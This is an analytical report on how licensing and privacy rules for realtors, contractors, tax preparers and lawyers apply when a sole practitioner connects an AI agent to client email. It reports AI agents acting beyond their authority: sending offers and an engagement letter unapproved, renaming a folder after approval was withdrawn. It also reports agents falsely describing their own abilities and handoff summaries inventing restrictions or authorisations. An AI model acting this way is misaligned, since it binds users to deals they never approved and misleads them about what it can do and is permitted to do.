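A written advisory from California's real estate department says that using an AI tool for work that requires a licence "may be equivalent" to giving that work to an unlicensed person, which is a violation. In *How AI Tools Are Exposing MLS Data (and Your Brokerage) to Risk*, Kearns (2026) cites Art Carter, who runs the state's largest listing service, as saying that the department considers an AI tool to be an unlicensed assistant under the brokerage's control. That account is second-hand and firmer than the advisory's wording.

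Scheduling is probably safe to delegate to an AI agent. The Montana Department of Labor and Industry's *Unlicensed Assistant Guidelines* let unlicensed assistants schedule showings, confirm appointments and answer questions by quoting published information. South Carolina bars unlicensed staff from explaining or negotiating contracts, and from answering questions about financing or closing unless the information is public.

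Answering a single email can cross that line. Suppose the Okafors write, "Could we come at two on Saturday, and would the sellers help with closing costs?" An assistant that confirms the time is scheduling, but it may be negotiating if it also answers the question about closing costs. The same Gmail scope covers both answers, so Google can't stop the second one. According to the National Association of Realtors (NAR), its chief data officer, David Conroy, has warned brokers that an agentic tool could continue past the point where a licensed person should take over.

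South Carolina's wording could lead to a different result. Its list of forbidden tasks applies to an unlicensed "individual", and section 40-57-820 attributes a program's violations to the licensee. If the assistant's acts count as Ruth's own, her licence might already allow her to explain a contract correctly through it. Under California's comparison, even a correct explanation could be a violation. The Restatement's view that a program is an instrument of its user fits South Carolina's approach better, but the statute doesn't settle the question. California's reading is safer for a licensee to follow.

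California's department also expects licensees to review and approve AI output before relying on it in communications with consumers. If Ruth chose "Always allow" for replies to buyers, she would go against that guidance even if every message were harmless.

### Client data and the client's agreement

The table compares the rules on client data. For further contrast, it includes the *Artificial Intelligence Guideline* from BCFSA, which regulates real estate in British Columbia.

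| Place | Status | Client data | Client's agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina | Binding law, not specific to AI | Keep confidences that could hurt the client's sale or purchase, during and after the relationship | Written consent before disclosure, with a few exceptions |
| California | Guidance that cites binding law | Keep confidential or sensitive data out of "public or unsecured" platforms; find out what a tool collects, keeps and shares | No separate rule; comply with privacy law |
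| North Carolina | Guidance | Protect identifying data, such as birth dates and Social Security numbers | Get permission before using AI tools with such data |
| Mississippi | Guidance | Avoid entering personal data, including names, phone numbers and email addresses | "Advisable" for using AI at all; informed consent before entering personal data |
| Louisiana | Guidance | Never enter confidential or identifying data into public platforms | Not mentioned |
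| British Columbia | Guidance that interprets binding law | Avoid entering confidential data unless certain that the tool doesn't store or use it | Informed consent before using client data; express consent before using AI tools |
| New Zealand | Guidance | Consider privacy and confidentiality duties; government advice is not to enter client data into external tools | Consider what consent is required |

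Taken literally, Mississippi's guidelines cover almost any message to Ruth, since a showing request usually contains a name, an email address and a phone number. North Carolina's examples are of more sensitive information, so a request for a Saturday appointment might not be covered. California's advisory refers licensees to the California Consumer Privacy Act, whose main duties fall on larger businesses, so the advisory may give a sole agent little guidance on consent.

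In some states, licensees who use AI have only their general duties to guide them. The Texas Real Estate Commission's *BRAC Discusses Inactive License Education, AI, and Industry Transparency* (2026) reports that an advisory committee was still discussing AI in July and inviting public comments.

Mississippi's commission suggests getting the client's consent to AI in the brokerage agreement, the contract a client signs to hire the brokerage. This is practical, but a clause in a long contract can have the same weakness as a consent screen. When a brokerage wants to represent both the buyer and the seller in the same sale, South Carolina already requires informed written consent from both, and the law presumes their consent is informed if they sign the commission's form. This is effective consent in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, even if the clients didn't understand what they signed.

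The form is still more specific than Google's consent screen. It names the transaction, states that the clients can refuse, and lists four kinds of information that the brokerage may not pass to the other side, including whether a seller would accept less than the asking price. A commission could write a similar form for AI access. But Ruth couldn't truthfully promise on it that her assistant would be unable to open emails about price, because no Gmail scope excludes them.

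### Entering data and granting access

Most of this guidance is written as if a licensee gives an AI tool information piece by piece, such as by typing into a chat window or uploading a document. Mississippi's commission warns about client information "inserted into an AI platform", and Louisiana's tells licensees never to "enter" it. New Zealand's authority says the privacy risk arises because using generative AI "involves inputting data into the tool".

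Someone pasting an inspection report into a chatbot can see which client it concerns and remove the name first. When Ruth connects her mailbox, she enters nothing, but the assistant can now open every client's messages, including those she has forgotten. She never has to handle a particular client's document after that, so she has no similar occasion to stop and think about the rule.

A regulator would very likely read "enter" in Louisiana's rule to cover information that arrives through a connector as well as information a licensee pastes in. On a narrow reading, Ruth's connection complies because she never entered anything, but that can't be what the commission wants. The rule exists because a platform may keep or use client information, and it makes no difference to the client how the platform got it.

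On a broad reading, it is unclear when the information counts as entered. Ruth might enter data about all 240 households in her mailbox when she clicks Allow, or only about the clients whose messages the assistant opens, perhaps a dozen in the earlier example of a search for "Saturday showing". The second answer seems better, because a message that the assistant never opens doesn't reach the model. But then Ruth can't know when she agrees whose data she will enter, since the model chooses what to open.

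Louisiana's ban covers only public AI platforms, and California's covers "public or unsecured" ones, but neither regulator defines "public." A free chatbot account presumably counts, but a paid assistant with a privacy policy and access to a private mailbox might not, even if the same company runs both.

California's advisory comes closest to covering account access. It acknowledges that many AI platforms "require access to consumer data" and tells licensees to find out what a tool collects before they use it. Outside real estate, regulators have begun to address access directly. *GenAI*, from FINRA, the body that oversees US securities brokers, suggests that firms consider "how to monitor agent system access and data handling" and how to restrict what an agent can do.

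South Carolina's confidentiality duty avoids the problem because it predates these tools and doesn't depend on how information gets out. A licensee must protect a client's confidences whether they could leak through gossip, a lost folder or a connector. It is less clear whether letting an AI company's software read a message counts as disclosing it. An assistant that only reads messages might qualify as an ordinary office service, like the spam filter discussed earlier, but one that sends a buyer the lowest price the seller will accept clearly doesn't.

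The duty could also apply between colleagues. When one brokerage assigns separate agents to the buyer and the seller, South Carolina lets each agent share the client's confidences with the broker-in-charge but not with the other agent. If both agents connected their mailboxes to a shared brokerage assistant, the assistant would have access to both clients' confidences even if neither agent had told the other anything.

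### What Ruth would have to know, and whom she would have to ask

To follow California's advisory, Ruth would need to find out what data her showing scheduler collects, how long it keeps the data, and whether it shares and how it protects the data. The consent screen partly answers the first question by showing what the scheduler could collect, though not what it does collect. To understand even that much, she would have to realise that "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account" includes mail from clients whose sales closed years ago, and that the permission continues after Saturday's showing.

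The scope descriptions don't give the other three answers. She would need the privacy policies of the assistant's maker and, if a different company runs the connector, of that company too. She would also need to know that removing the connection may leave saved chats behind. California's department doesn't mention scopes, so a licensee who has never heard the word wouldn't be prompted to look for any of this.

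Working out which clients to ask is harder. The answer depends on the state and on how broadly its regulator reads the rule:

- South Carolina requires written consent to disclose a client's confidences, and the duty continues after the sale. If letting the assistant read them counts as disclosure, Ruth would have to ask the 120 past clients as well as her current ones.
- In North Carolina, she should get permission from the clients whose identifying data the tool will use.
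- Mississippi's guidelines call for informed consent from "the individual whose information is used". That could include the households on the other side of her sales, 240 in all, and everyone who asked to see a house but didn't buy it.
- British Columbia's guideline would have her ask every client before using the tool at all.

A new clause in Ruth's brokerage agreements would help only gradually. She represents 20 households a year, so after a year the clause would cover 20 of the 140 clients in her mailbox.

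If she asked her past clients and 119 agreed but one refused, no Gmail scope would let her exclude that client's messages. She would have to move those messages out of the account or not connect the assistant. She may not be able to delete old mail either, because South Carolina requires brokerages to keep certain transaction records for at least five years.

The rules would be manageable if Ruth connected the assistant only to a separate account for showing requests, as in the earlier example. The assistant couldn't read past clients' messages, and she would need agreement only from people with a current listing or a showing to arrange. The consultancy WAV Group's *The Strategic Reality for Real Estate Firms and MLSs* (2026) similarly argues that firms should treat AI as a separate user on every system and stop letting it share a person's login. If Ruth forwarded only the relevant threads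 to the assistant's own address, she would be choosing what to enter, which is the situation most of the guidance is written for.

### The Realtors' model policy

In March 2026, NAR issued its *AI Use Policy Template* for member brokerages. No brokerage has to adopt it, and NAR warns members not to rely on it as protection against liability. The template deals with AI agents much more directly than the state guidance does, and its glossary gives automatically scheduling showings as an example of agentic AI.

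Under the template, staff may use only plugins and integrations the brokerage has approved. A human must supervise an AI agent's high-impact decisions, which include communications with clients. The agent may not run fully autonomously without human review or do work that requires a licence. The brokerage should keep logs of AI use "where feasible" and an inventory of its AI tools that records each tool's level of data access.

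That inventory is the most useful item for Ruth's case, because whoever fills it in would have to find out what her scheduler can open. But the template has gaps. One rule forbids staff to "grant access to AI tools" outside the brokerage without approval, which appears to cover who may use the tools, not what the tools may open. Another bans entering a client's full financial records into any AI tool, approved or not. If giving a tool access to a mailbox counts as entering the records in it, a brokerage could hardly approve any assistant that reads an agent's main mailbox, where loan approvals routinely arrive.

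The template also requires a person to review every AI-generated message before it goes to a client or consumer. For Ruth's showing requests, that could again mean 960 approvals a year. NAR's policy therefore depends on repeated approval, which people get worse at over time.

The policy also assumes that the brokerage has someone to do the checking. It calls for an "AI Oversight Lead" who approves tools, but NAR itself says a typical brokerage has two licensees. One would have to review the other's tools, probably with no more technical knowledge than the other has.

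NAR members also have a professional duty of confidentiality. Under Article 1 of NAR's code of ethics, members pledge to "protect and promote the interests of their client" (quoted in *What’s New in NAR’s 2026 Code of Ethics & Standards of Practice*, from GAAR, a local Realtors' association). The code's Standard of Practice 1-9 forbids members to knowingly reveal a client's confidential information, even after the relationship ends.

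### Listing services and shared passwords

Ruth's access to a multiple listing service (MLS), the database in which brokerages share their listings, comes with stricter rules. Canopy MLS imposes an immediate $1,000 fine for sharing a password and specifically forbids giving one to a virtual assistant service (*Never share your MLS password, for any reason*, 2025). An unlicensed human assistant can apply for access through a separate process. From 2027, MLS Now will also charge $1,000 for sharing login details, with no waivers.

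These rules are clear, but they cover password sharing, which OAuth was designed to avoid. A chatbot's browser extension doesn't need Ruth's MLS password either, because she is already logged in. Victor Lund of WAV Group told Kearns that such an extension can see every page an agent views, including confidential listings, and that the exposure "looks completely like normal behavior". WAV Group built software to control AI access to listing data, so Lund has a commercial interest in the problem, but the technical point is sound for extensions with permission to read pages.

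Some listing services are building narrower connections. Bright MLS, which has more than 100,000 subscribers, planned to open an MCP server in September 2026 that would let subscribers' AI assistants query its data directly and let Bright track the use. WAV Group's NexusRE software applies permission rules to every query. An MLS may therefore soon have finer control over how AI agents use its listings, which sellers want people to see, than Ruth has over how they use her sellers' private emails.

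### Whether liability makes consent better informed

Regulators would probably reply that a licensee's duty applies whether or not she understood the tool. Clients can't inspect Ruth's software, and she chose it, profits from it and is the person they trusted. Excusing licensees who could prove they hadn't read the consent screen would protect the least careful ones most.

That is a good argument for holding her responsible, but it doesn't show that she is informed. Section 40-57-820 applies after a violation and doesn't require anyone to explain the grant to her beforehand. Liability could still improve her consent by giving her a reason to read the scope descriptions, ask the vendor questions, or use a separate account. The strength of that reason depends on the penalty and the chance of facing it.

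South Carolina's commission can fine a licensee up to $10,000 per violation. If one in every 1,000 agents who connected a mailbox received the maximum fine each year, the average cost would be $10 per agent a year, which is too little to motivate someone to spend an afternoon studying OAuth. Losing a licence would be far worse, and fear of that may influence agents more than the average fine does.

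No published case has come to light in which a real estate regulator disciplined a licensee for giving an AI agent access to client data. Licensees may still have broken the rules, since a client would first have to discover the leak and connect it to the assistant. Investigations in South Carolina are confidential and can take 150 days before any hearing, although final orders go on a public docket. Without an example, Ruth has little guidance on which connections would get her into trouble.

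Holding a licensee liable also can't give her information she has no way to get. The National Association of Realtors (NAR, 2026) made this argument on behalf of its 1.4 million members in an August letter to Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee. It wrote that most real estate professionals know too little about how AI tools work, and have too little technical skill, to judge them. It asked Congress to make developers liable for faults in their systems. Members would stay responsible for their own conduct, but not for "latent defects they cannot reasonably prevent".

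The phrase "latent defect" comes from house sales. South Carolina, for example, doesn't require licensees to discover a property's latent defects. The phrase fits some of an AI assistant's faults, since Ruth can't practically find out that a model sometimes mixes up two clients. But the scope of mailbox access isn't a latent defect, because Google describes the permission as covering the whole account and a licensee can reasonably learn what that means. NAR is also lobbying to limit its members' liability, and in a template issued five months earlier it told them to investigate vendors' "data practices and model development processes" before adopting a tool. That instruction is unrealistic if most members can't evaluate AI systems.

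A rule's wording also affects how much a licensee gains by learning what access they are granting. NAR's ethics code forbids "knowingly" revealing confidences, so a member who never understood the access they granted has an excuse. South Carolina's duty to preserve a client's confidences doesn't include that word, so ignorance is less of an excuse and Ruth has more reason to find out what she is agreeing to.

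NAR proposes a plain-language AI "nutrition label" that would describe a tool's intended uses, its limitations and how it handles consumer data. Such a label could answer some of California's questions better than a privacy policy does, especially if it listed what the tool can open in a connected account. NAR's letter doesn't request that list. NAR also asks for warnings when users "attempt to submit information" that could create privacy risks. Ruth wouldn't see these warnings after connecting her mailbox, because the assistant would fetch the messages itself.

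## What contractors, tax preparers and lawyers must do before sharing client data

Building contractors have less guidance than Ruth does. No state contractor board appears to have published guidance on using AI with client data, and contractor licensing laws deal mainly with workmanship, money and contracts. Those laws still matter when a contractor connects an AI agent to his email and accounting software, because the agent can change a customer's price.

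### What a contractor's licence covers

In California, a home improvement project costing more than $500 needs a written contract, according to the Contractors State License Board's *Terms of Agreement*, a guide for homeowners. Each licensed firm has a qualifying individual, whose experience and exam results qualified the firm for its licence. Section 7068.1 of the state's Business and Professions Code makes that person responsible for supervising the firm's construction work.

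People who sell or negotiate home improvement contracts for a contractor generally have to register with the board, but those who contact homeowners only to schedule appointments for a registered salesperson do not. Similarly, an unlicensed real estate assistant may book a showing but not negotiate. An AI agent that arranges a visit to measure a kitchen is probably doing work that doesn't require registration. If the agent negotiates the price, it is doing work for which an employee would have to register, but the requirement applies to people, and the board hasn't explained how it would treat software.

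Florida's supervision rule covers more of the office's work. Section 489.1195 of its statutes requires the licensed person who qualifies the firm to supervise all its operations and its finances, including those of each job, unless the firm has a separate financial officer. This duty would cover an AI agent that edits invoices, although the statute doesn't mention software.

Neither state's licensing law holds contractors to anything like the duty of confidentiality that South Carolina imposes on real estate agents. Contractors must instead follow laws that apply to businesses generally. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive practices, so a contractor who promises never to share customers' details could violate it by letting an AI company read them. California's Civil Code (section 1798.81.5) requires businesses to protect certain personal information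 with reasonable security. If they disclose it to another company under a contract, the contract must generally require that company to do the same.

The California list is narrow. It includes a name combined with a Social Security or driver's licence number, and a login combined with its password, but not a house alarm code or a family's holiday dates, even though these would help a burglar.

### A price change the contractor didn't write

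Suppose Luis, a California contractor with four employees, has agreed to remodel Mrs Hall's kitchen for $48,000. He has connected an AI agent to his email and accounting software to keep his estimates current. A supplier writes that the cabinets will cost $3,200 more. The agent updates the estimate and emails Mrs Hall, under Luis's name, that her new total is $51,200.

Mrs Hall doesn't owe the extra money. Counsel Stack's *California § 7159.6* (2026) reproduces section 7159.6 of the Business and Professions Code, under which a change order is enforceable against a buyer only if it states the scope of the work, the amount added or subtracted, and the effect on progress payments or the completion date. The agent's email states only an amount. *Requirements For Home Improvement Contracts* also quotes a notice carried in California contracts, which says that a change order becomes part of the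 contract once both parties have signed it, before the work it covers begins. A better agent could draft a complete change order, but Mrs Hall could still refuse to sign it.

If Mrs Hall replied "Fine, go ahead", the order would still lack the required contents. Luis might recover something anyway, because the section preserves a contractor's right to seek payment on other legal grounds for work performed (Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023)). Those grounds exist to prevent unjust enrichment. They would help him if she had asked for better cabinets, but much less if a supplier had raised its price, since she would be getting only the cabinets she had already agreed to buy.

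The same section also protects Luis, since a buyer can't require him to do extra or changed work without authorising it in writing. But the rules on what a change order must contain limit only what he can enforce against Mrs Hall. Suppose the agent instead offers her $6,000 off if she gives up the kitchen island, which saves Luis only $2,000, and she accepts in writing. If he is bound by the offer, he loses $4,000. Ordinary contract law would decide whether he is, and he probably is, because under the agency and electronic-contract rules described earlier, a program's message generally counts as its user's own. He could argue that the offer was a mistake, and his argument would be stronger if the discount was so large that she must have realised it was one.

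Luis's click on the consent screen makes almost no difference to either result. Mrs Hall's obligations depend on the change order, and Luis's depend on the message his software sent her. He would still be bound by the deal even if he proved he had thought the agent could only read his accounts. Refusing the permission to send mail would have made a difference, because the agent could then only have drafted the message for him to check.

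### Section 7216 and the tax preparer's client

Tax preparers face much stricter rules on client data. Section 7216 of the US tax code makes it a crime for a preparer to knowingly or recklessly disclose a client's tax return information, or use it for anything other than preparing the return, unless an exception applies or the client has consented. According to AI Lab Library's *Lesson 12*, part of an unofficial study guide, the penalty is up to a year in prison and usually a fine of up to $1,000. Under section 6713, a preparer can also owe a civil penalty even if they didn't act knowingly or recklessly. *When Is Consent Enough?* gives the amount as $250 per violation, up to $10,000 a year. A preparer who unlawfully disclosed 120 clients' information through one connection would reach the annual limit at the fortieth client.

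The tax rules define "tax return information" and "disclosure" broadly enough to cover a mailbox connected to an AI agent. Tax return information includes even a name or address that a client supplied for the return, according to the regulation quoted in Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI*. Disclosure means making the information known "to any person in any manner" (The Tax Adviser's *The many implications of Sec. 7216*). Unlike much of the real estate guidance, this definition doesn't depend on whether someone "entered" the information.

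It is still unsettled whether information becomes "known" to a person when an AI company's servers process it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had issued no guidance on that question as of June 2026, according to AI Lab Library's *AI in Tax Practice* (2026). A company is legally a person, so a cautious preparer would assume that the information does become known to one.

A tax preparer doesn't need a client's consent to share information with another preparer in the United States who assists with a return or provides auxiliary services, as long as the recipient makes no substantive determinations affecting the client's tax (The Tax Adviser). Tax software companies can count as preparers for this purpose. General-purpose language models don't clearly qualify, according to AI Lab Library's *Lesson 3*.

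An agent that files receipts in folders would fit this exception more easily than one that decides whether a home office is deductible, but the same agent could do both. The preparer would also have to find out where the AI company processes the data, which Google's consent screen doesn't show.

Unless an exception applies, the preparer needs the client's written consent, under rules the IRS finalised in *Guidance Necessary To Facilitate Electronic Tax Administration* (2008). The consent must name the recipient and describe what information will be shared and why. The client must sign before the data is shared, and the consent lapses after a year unless it specifies another period (AI Lab Library's *Lesson 4*). Consent is generally invalid if the preparer made it a condition of doing the client's taxes. A sentence in the engagement letter such as "we may use AI" doesn't meet these requirements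 (AI Lab Library's *Engagement-Letter AI Clause, TEMPLATE*).

This form includes much of what Ruth's consent screen lacks, such as a purpose and an end date, and the person whose data will be shared is the one who signs it. A client can still sign without reading it. The form is also better suited to a single transfer, such as sending last year's return to a mortgage lender, than to an agent's continuing access. To describe that access accurately, a preparer might have to write that it covers any email the client has ever sent them, if the software opens it while looking for something else.

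### Checking the vendor

The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule (16 CFR part 314) treats tax preparers as financial institutions and requires them to oversee their service providers. A preparer must take reasonable steps to choose providers capable of protecting customer information, require that protection by contract, and reassess the providers periodically. Businesses with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some requirements, such as the written risk assessment and the incident response plan, but they must still oversee their service providers.

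The rule also requires preparers to limit each authorised user to the customer information that user needs. If an AI company counts as an authorised user, a Gmail permission that covers the whole mailbox is hard to reconcile with this requirement.

In June 2026, the IRS office that disciplines tax practitioners told them to use "only secure, enterprise-approved AI" for client data, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*. The office expects practitioners to understand how their AI systems work and where errors may arise, and expects firms to vet outside tools. Its authority covers lawyers, certified public accountants and other authorised practitioners, but not everyone who prepares returns for money. It is also unclear what "enterprise-approved" means for a preparer who works alone and has no one else to approve the tool.

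### When a client's consent to a lawyer's AI is informed

Lawyers have the most detailed guidance on what makes consent to AI informed. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises that a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before putting information about the case into a self-learning AI tool, meaning one whose later answers could reveal that information to somebody else. General wording in an engagement letter isn't enough. The lawyer has to explain why she wants to use the tool, what kinds of information it will receive, how others might use that information against the client, and how the tool will help with the case.

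Under the opinion, lawyers should also have a reasonable understanding of the tool, though they need not become experts. They should read the tool's terms and privacy policy or consult somebody who has. ABA opinions are advisory, and each state sets its own rules.

Some commentators read the opinion as requiring consent for nearly every use of AI with client information. Leben, a law professor and former appellate judge, disagrees in *AI, Confidentiality, and the Stratified Legal Profession*, arguing that the requirement depends on how a tool is designed. Lawyers can disclose information without express consent when that is an appropriate part of handling the case. In 1999, the ABA accepted that they could use ordinary unencrypted email, even though the provider's administrators could see messages. On Leben's view, lawyers might not need special consent to use a paid tool that doesn't train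 on a client's information and keeps it only briefly.

That argument seems right for a lawyer who pastes in one contract, but it is weaker for a connected mailbox. An email provider's access to messages is incidental to delivering them, whereas an AI agent has to read them to do its task. The careful sole practitioner in Leben's example also enters only the information a task needs and generally avoids very sensitive records. Once she connects her mailbox, the agent selects what to read, so she can no longer take either precaution herself.

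The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that agents may have lasting access to email, calendars and client files, and tells lawyers to "carefully evaluate and limit the scope of such access". Lawyers must not let an agent send client information outside the firm without appropriate safeguards and human review. They generally need informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that may present material risks to confidentiality or security.

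Before using an agent, a California lawyer must also understand which data it can access and when it may act without prompting, and must reassess the agent as it changes. An update like the one that let Claude's Gmail connector send mail would require a reassessment. These rules come closer than any others described here to requiring that professionals give informed consent themselves when they grant an agent access.

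Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) explain in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* that the state's Supreme Court asked the bar to consider addressing agents. The bar has since sought feedback on *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The proposals that Mohebbi and Brewer describe would change the official comments on the rules, not the rules themselves.

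The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) describes an AI agent that is told to win a client and sends an engagement letter without consulting the lawyer. The recipient might reasonably believe that she now has a lawyer, and in Oregon that belief can create an attorney-client relationship. The bar considers it prudent to require a lawyer's approval for autonomous actions. It also tells lawyers to check the companies whose software a vendor relies on, because client information may reach those companies too.

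Like Luis, the Oregon lawyer could acquire obligations through a message she never saw. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) notes that the opinion doesn't settle whether she would also be bound by a fee the agent quoted.

Other states have focused on responsibility. Under Colorado's rules, lawyers may now be held accountable for violations resulting from technology they use "directly or indirectly" (Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct*). In Alabama, a lawyer who uses an AI tool without basic checks on how it works and what it can get wrong has not met the duty of competence, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026).

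There is little evidence yet of how regulators would enforce these requirements against careless account access. The three California discipline matters involving AI that Mohebbi and Brewer mention all concerned made-up legal authorities in court filings. A judge can check a citation far more easily than a client can find out that an agent read her file.

### The three occupations compared

| Occupation | Must the client agree? | Must the professional understand the tool? | Must the professional vet the vendor? |
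| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building contractor (California) | To a price change, in writing. No licensing rule on sharing data | No specific rule | No licensing rule. State law requires a security contract for some personal data |
| Tax preparer | Yes, in writing and in advance, unless an exception applies | Yes, if the IRS office's rules cover the preparer | Yes, under the Safeguards Rule |
| Lawyer | Yes, if the tool poses a material risk to confidentiality. Otherwise often unsettled | Yes, to a reasonable degree | Yes, through the duties of competence and confidentiality |

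These rules differ more because of each profession's history than because of the harm a leak could do. A tax preparer needs a legal basis even to disclose a client's address, but Luis, a contractor, can give an AI company the same address, the alarm code and the week the house will be empty without breaking any specific licensing rule.

### Whether a sole trader could follow the stricter rules

Many tax preparers and lawyers already work alone under these rules, so a sole trader's size doesn't justify an exemption. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* applies its guidance equally to sole practitioners and large firms, while acknowledging that their resources differ. The published rules don't show whether small practices comply.

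Cost is the main objection. Suppose Luis takes on 30 jobs a year and has six years of email. Spending ten minutes with each new customer to explain the agent and get a signature would take five hours a year. A day spent reading the vendor's terms and testing the settings would bring the first year's total to 13 hours, or $1,040 at $80 an hour. Asking his 180 past customers as well would add 30 hours, or $2,400, and some of them would never reply. He wouldn't need to ask past customers if he connected the agent to a new mailbox used only for current jobs.

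If the agent saved him two hours a week, or about 100 hours a year, 13 hours of preparation would be worthwhile. The harder problem is that he might spend a day reading and still be unable to judge what he had read. He also can't negotiate the security terms that the Safeguards Rule requires in the contract, because a one-person business has to accept a large AI company's standard terms or go without the product.

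Leben raises the same concern about small law practices. If ethics committees treat the most secure product as the minimum, lawyers who can't buy it will fall behind. He cites a Colorado case from March 2026 in which a federal court barred both sides from uploading confidential material to consumer AI platforms. The judge acknowledged that this would disadvantage the plaintiff, who had no lawyer and probably couldn't get business versions of those platforms. Leben prefers to weigh the sensitivity of the information and the likelihood of a leak against the cost, difficulty and side effects of further safeguards.

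Under that approach, a contractor would have to do little before sharing a message about tile colours and much more before sharing an alarm code. Luis could keep codes and holiday dates out of the connected mailbox, which takes almost no effort. For other messages, he could use a one-page form modelled on section 7216 that names the AI company, the purpose, the kinds of messages it may read and the date when access ends. The form would have to be separate from the main contract, which already includes several compulsory notices, or homeowners would probably treat it as just another notice.

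A licensing board or trade association could do much of the vetting once for everybody. If 1,000 contractors each spent eight hours on the same product's terms, they would spend 8,000 hours answering nearly the same questions. The ABA already lets lawyers rely on somebody else's reading of the terms, and a contractor board could similarly publish a review of common products and update it when their tools or settings change. Luis would still have to find which of his own emails contain alarm codes before clicking Allow, because a shared review couldn't cover the contents of his inbox.

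## Whether an agent should explain its own access

Under one proposal, before starting work and whenever its access changed, an AI agent would tell its user in plain words what it can read, change and send, what it can't do, and how to withdraw its access. Luis could then ask whether it can open the email with Mrs Hall's alarm code, and Ruth could ask about a seller's lowest price.

### What a conversation could add

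Google's description of gmail.modify doesn't mention particular emails, but in a conversation Ruth could ask whether "read" includes an inspection report from 2021. This would be similar to the comprehension check that Friedman and her collaborators suggest.

An agent could also remind Ruth of access she has forgotten. Few of the Google users in the 2021 study regularly reviewed their linked apps, but Ruth uses her assistant every day, so she would see the reminder without having to look for it.

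People with more training want better explanations too. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, only 27.1 per cent of software practitioners considered AI agents transparent. In the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, three of the twelve participants suggested a chat window where they could ask the agent about its reasons.

Plain wording would also help when users approve an action. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends confirmations that describe the action's external effect, such as "send this email to these recipients with this attachment", instead of a bare "continue?"

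All of this depends on the explanation being true. Google's staff write a scope description once, and everyone who grants that scope can check the same text. A model writes a new explanation each time and can make a new mistake in any of them.

### Whether models know what they can do

No published study appears to have asked agents what their account access covers and compared their answers with the permissions the access token grants. The closest evidence is about tools.

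In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that three models had solved and removed the tools that all three had used. This produced 1,036 tasks, and human checkers agreed that about 94 per cent of a sample were now impossible. Nine models then judged whether each task was feasible, using a list of the remaining tools. GPT-5.5 did best, but it judged 23.5 per cent of the impossible tasks feasible on average. The smallest Qwen model judged 73.9 per cent of them feasible.

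The test is harder than asking an agent whether it can send email, because the model has to predict which tools a task will need. Models would probably make fewer mistakes on simple questions like the email one. But some of Ruth's most important questions require the same kind of prediction as the test. For example, whether a seller's lowest price could reach a buyer depends on how the assistant might combine searching, drafting and forwarding.

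Models also deny abilities they have. In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues analysed, 204 of the 6,623 failures (3.1 per cent) involved agents misstating their own tools. One user complained that an agent had written "I can't email anyone" although it had a Gmail connector. Besides being a nuisance for anyone who wants an email sent, such a denial falsely reassures users who are deciding whether to worry about client data.

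*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) shows how such mistakes can persist. The study examined 450 conversations in which people seemed to expect something that a text-only chatbot couldn't do. The chatbot explicitly refused in only 30.7 per cent of them. One person asked for a reminder to phone somebody, and the chatbot replied that it had set one for 2pm, though it had no access to a calendar or clock. The conversations took place in 2023 and 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the refusal rate is out of date.

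The chatbot refused 62.9 per cent of the time when people wanted an image or other non-text output, which is hard to fake in text, and none of those people appeared to try again in another conversation. It refused only 25.3 per cent of the time when people expected it to read a web page, and 18 per cent of those people made the same assumption again. The people who wanted non-text output may have learned from visible failures, or those who were refused may have stopped using the chatbot. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that users should be able to see what a product can do somewhere other than the chat. They add that showing which expected features are missing may matter more than listing the ones present. Ruth is more likely to assume a limit that doesn't exist, such as that her showing scheduler can see only showing requests, so her display should show explicitly what else it can see.

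### Permissions that agents invent in their own notes

An agent's notes can also be wrong about what it is allowed to do. When a task grows too long for the model to work from all of its history at once, the software has the model write a handoff summary, discards most of the history and continues from the summary. Instructions can be lost this way, as the reports of mishandled files showed. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) asked whether summaries also add permissions or restrictions that nobody set.

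The agents worked on invented record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks. Each task came with a ledger of which actions the agent could take, which needed approval and which were forbidden, so every claim in a summary could be checked. A simple program flagged suspicious sentences, and two copies of Claude then read the flagged summaries. The table gives the results on tasks that Chu had not used to develop the method.

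| False statement in the summary | Qwen3-8B (1,044 summaries) | gpt-oss-20b (1,094 summaries) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented restriction | 13 (1.2%) | 26 (2.4%) |
| False authorisation | 1 (0.1%) | 14 (1.3%) |

The true rates may be higher, because nobody read the summaries that the program didn't flag. A human reader who checked 60 items also found unsupported statements in 12 that the two copies of Claude had not both confirmed.

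To learn whether these sentences changed behaviour, Chu restarted each task from the handoff, running the agent four times with the original summary and four times with neutral filler in place of the false sentences. The main test, planned in advance, covered 37 summaries with invented restrictions. Agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summaries and 119 of 148 with the filler, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.58). A follow-up found a larger drop, but the result depended heavily on a few tasks.

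False authorisations seemed to matter more. Replacing them with filler cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs. In one task, a man approved renaming a folder and later withdrew his approval, but the summary still presented the approval as valid. The agent renamed the folder in two of four runs with that summary and in none with the filler. But Chu pooled these results after seeing the data, and all the improvement came from gpt-oss-20b on four kinds of task. In a later set of runs, the fall was smaller, from 17 to 11 of 48, and not statistically significant.

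Both models are small, and larger commercial ones may behave differently. The agents also never saw the user's request again after the handoff, which may have made them rely on the summary more than agents in a real product would. If Ruth's assistant wrote one summary each working day at gpt-oss-20b's rates, it would invent about six restrictions and three authorisations a year.

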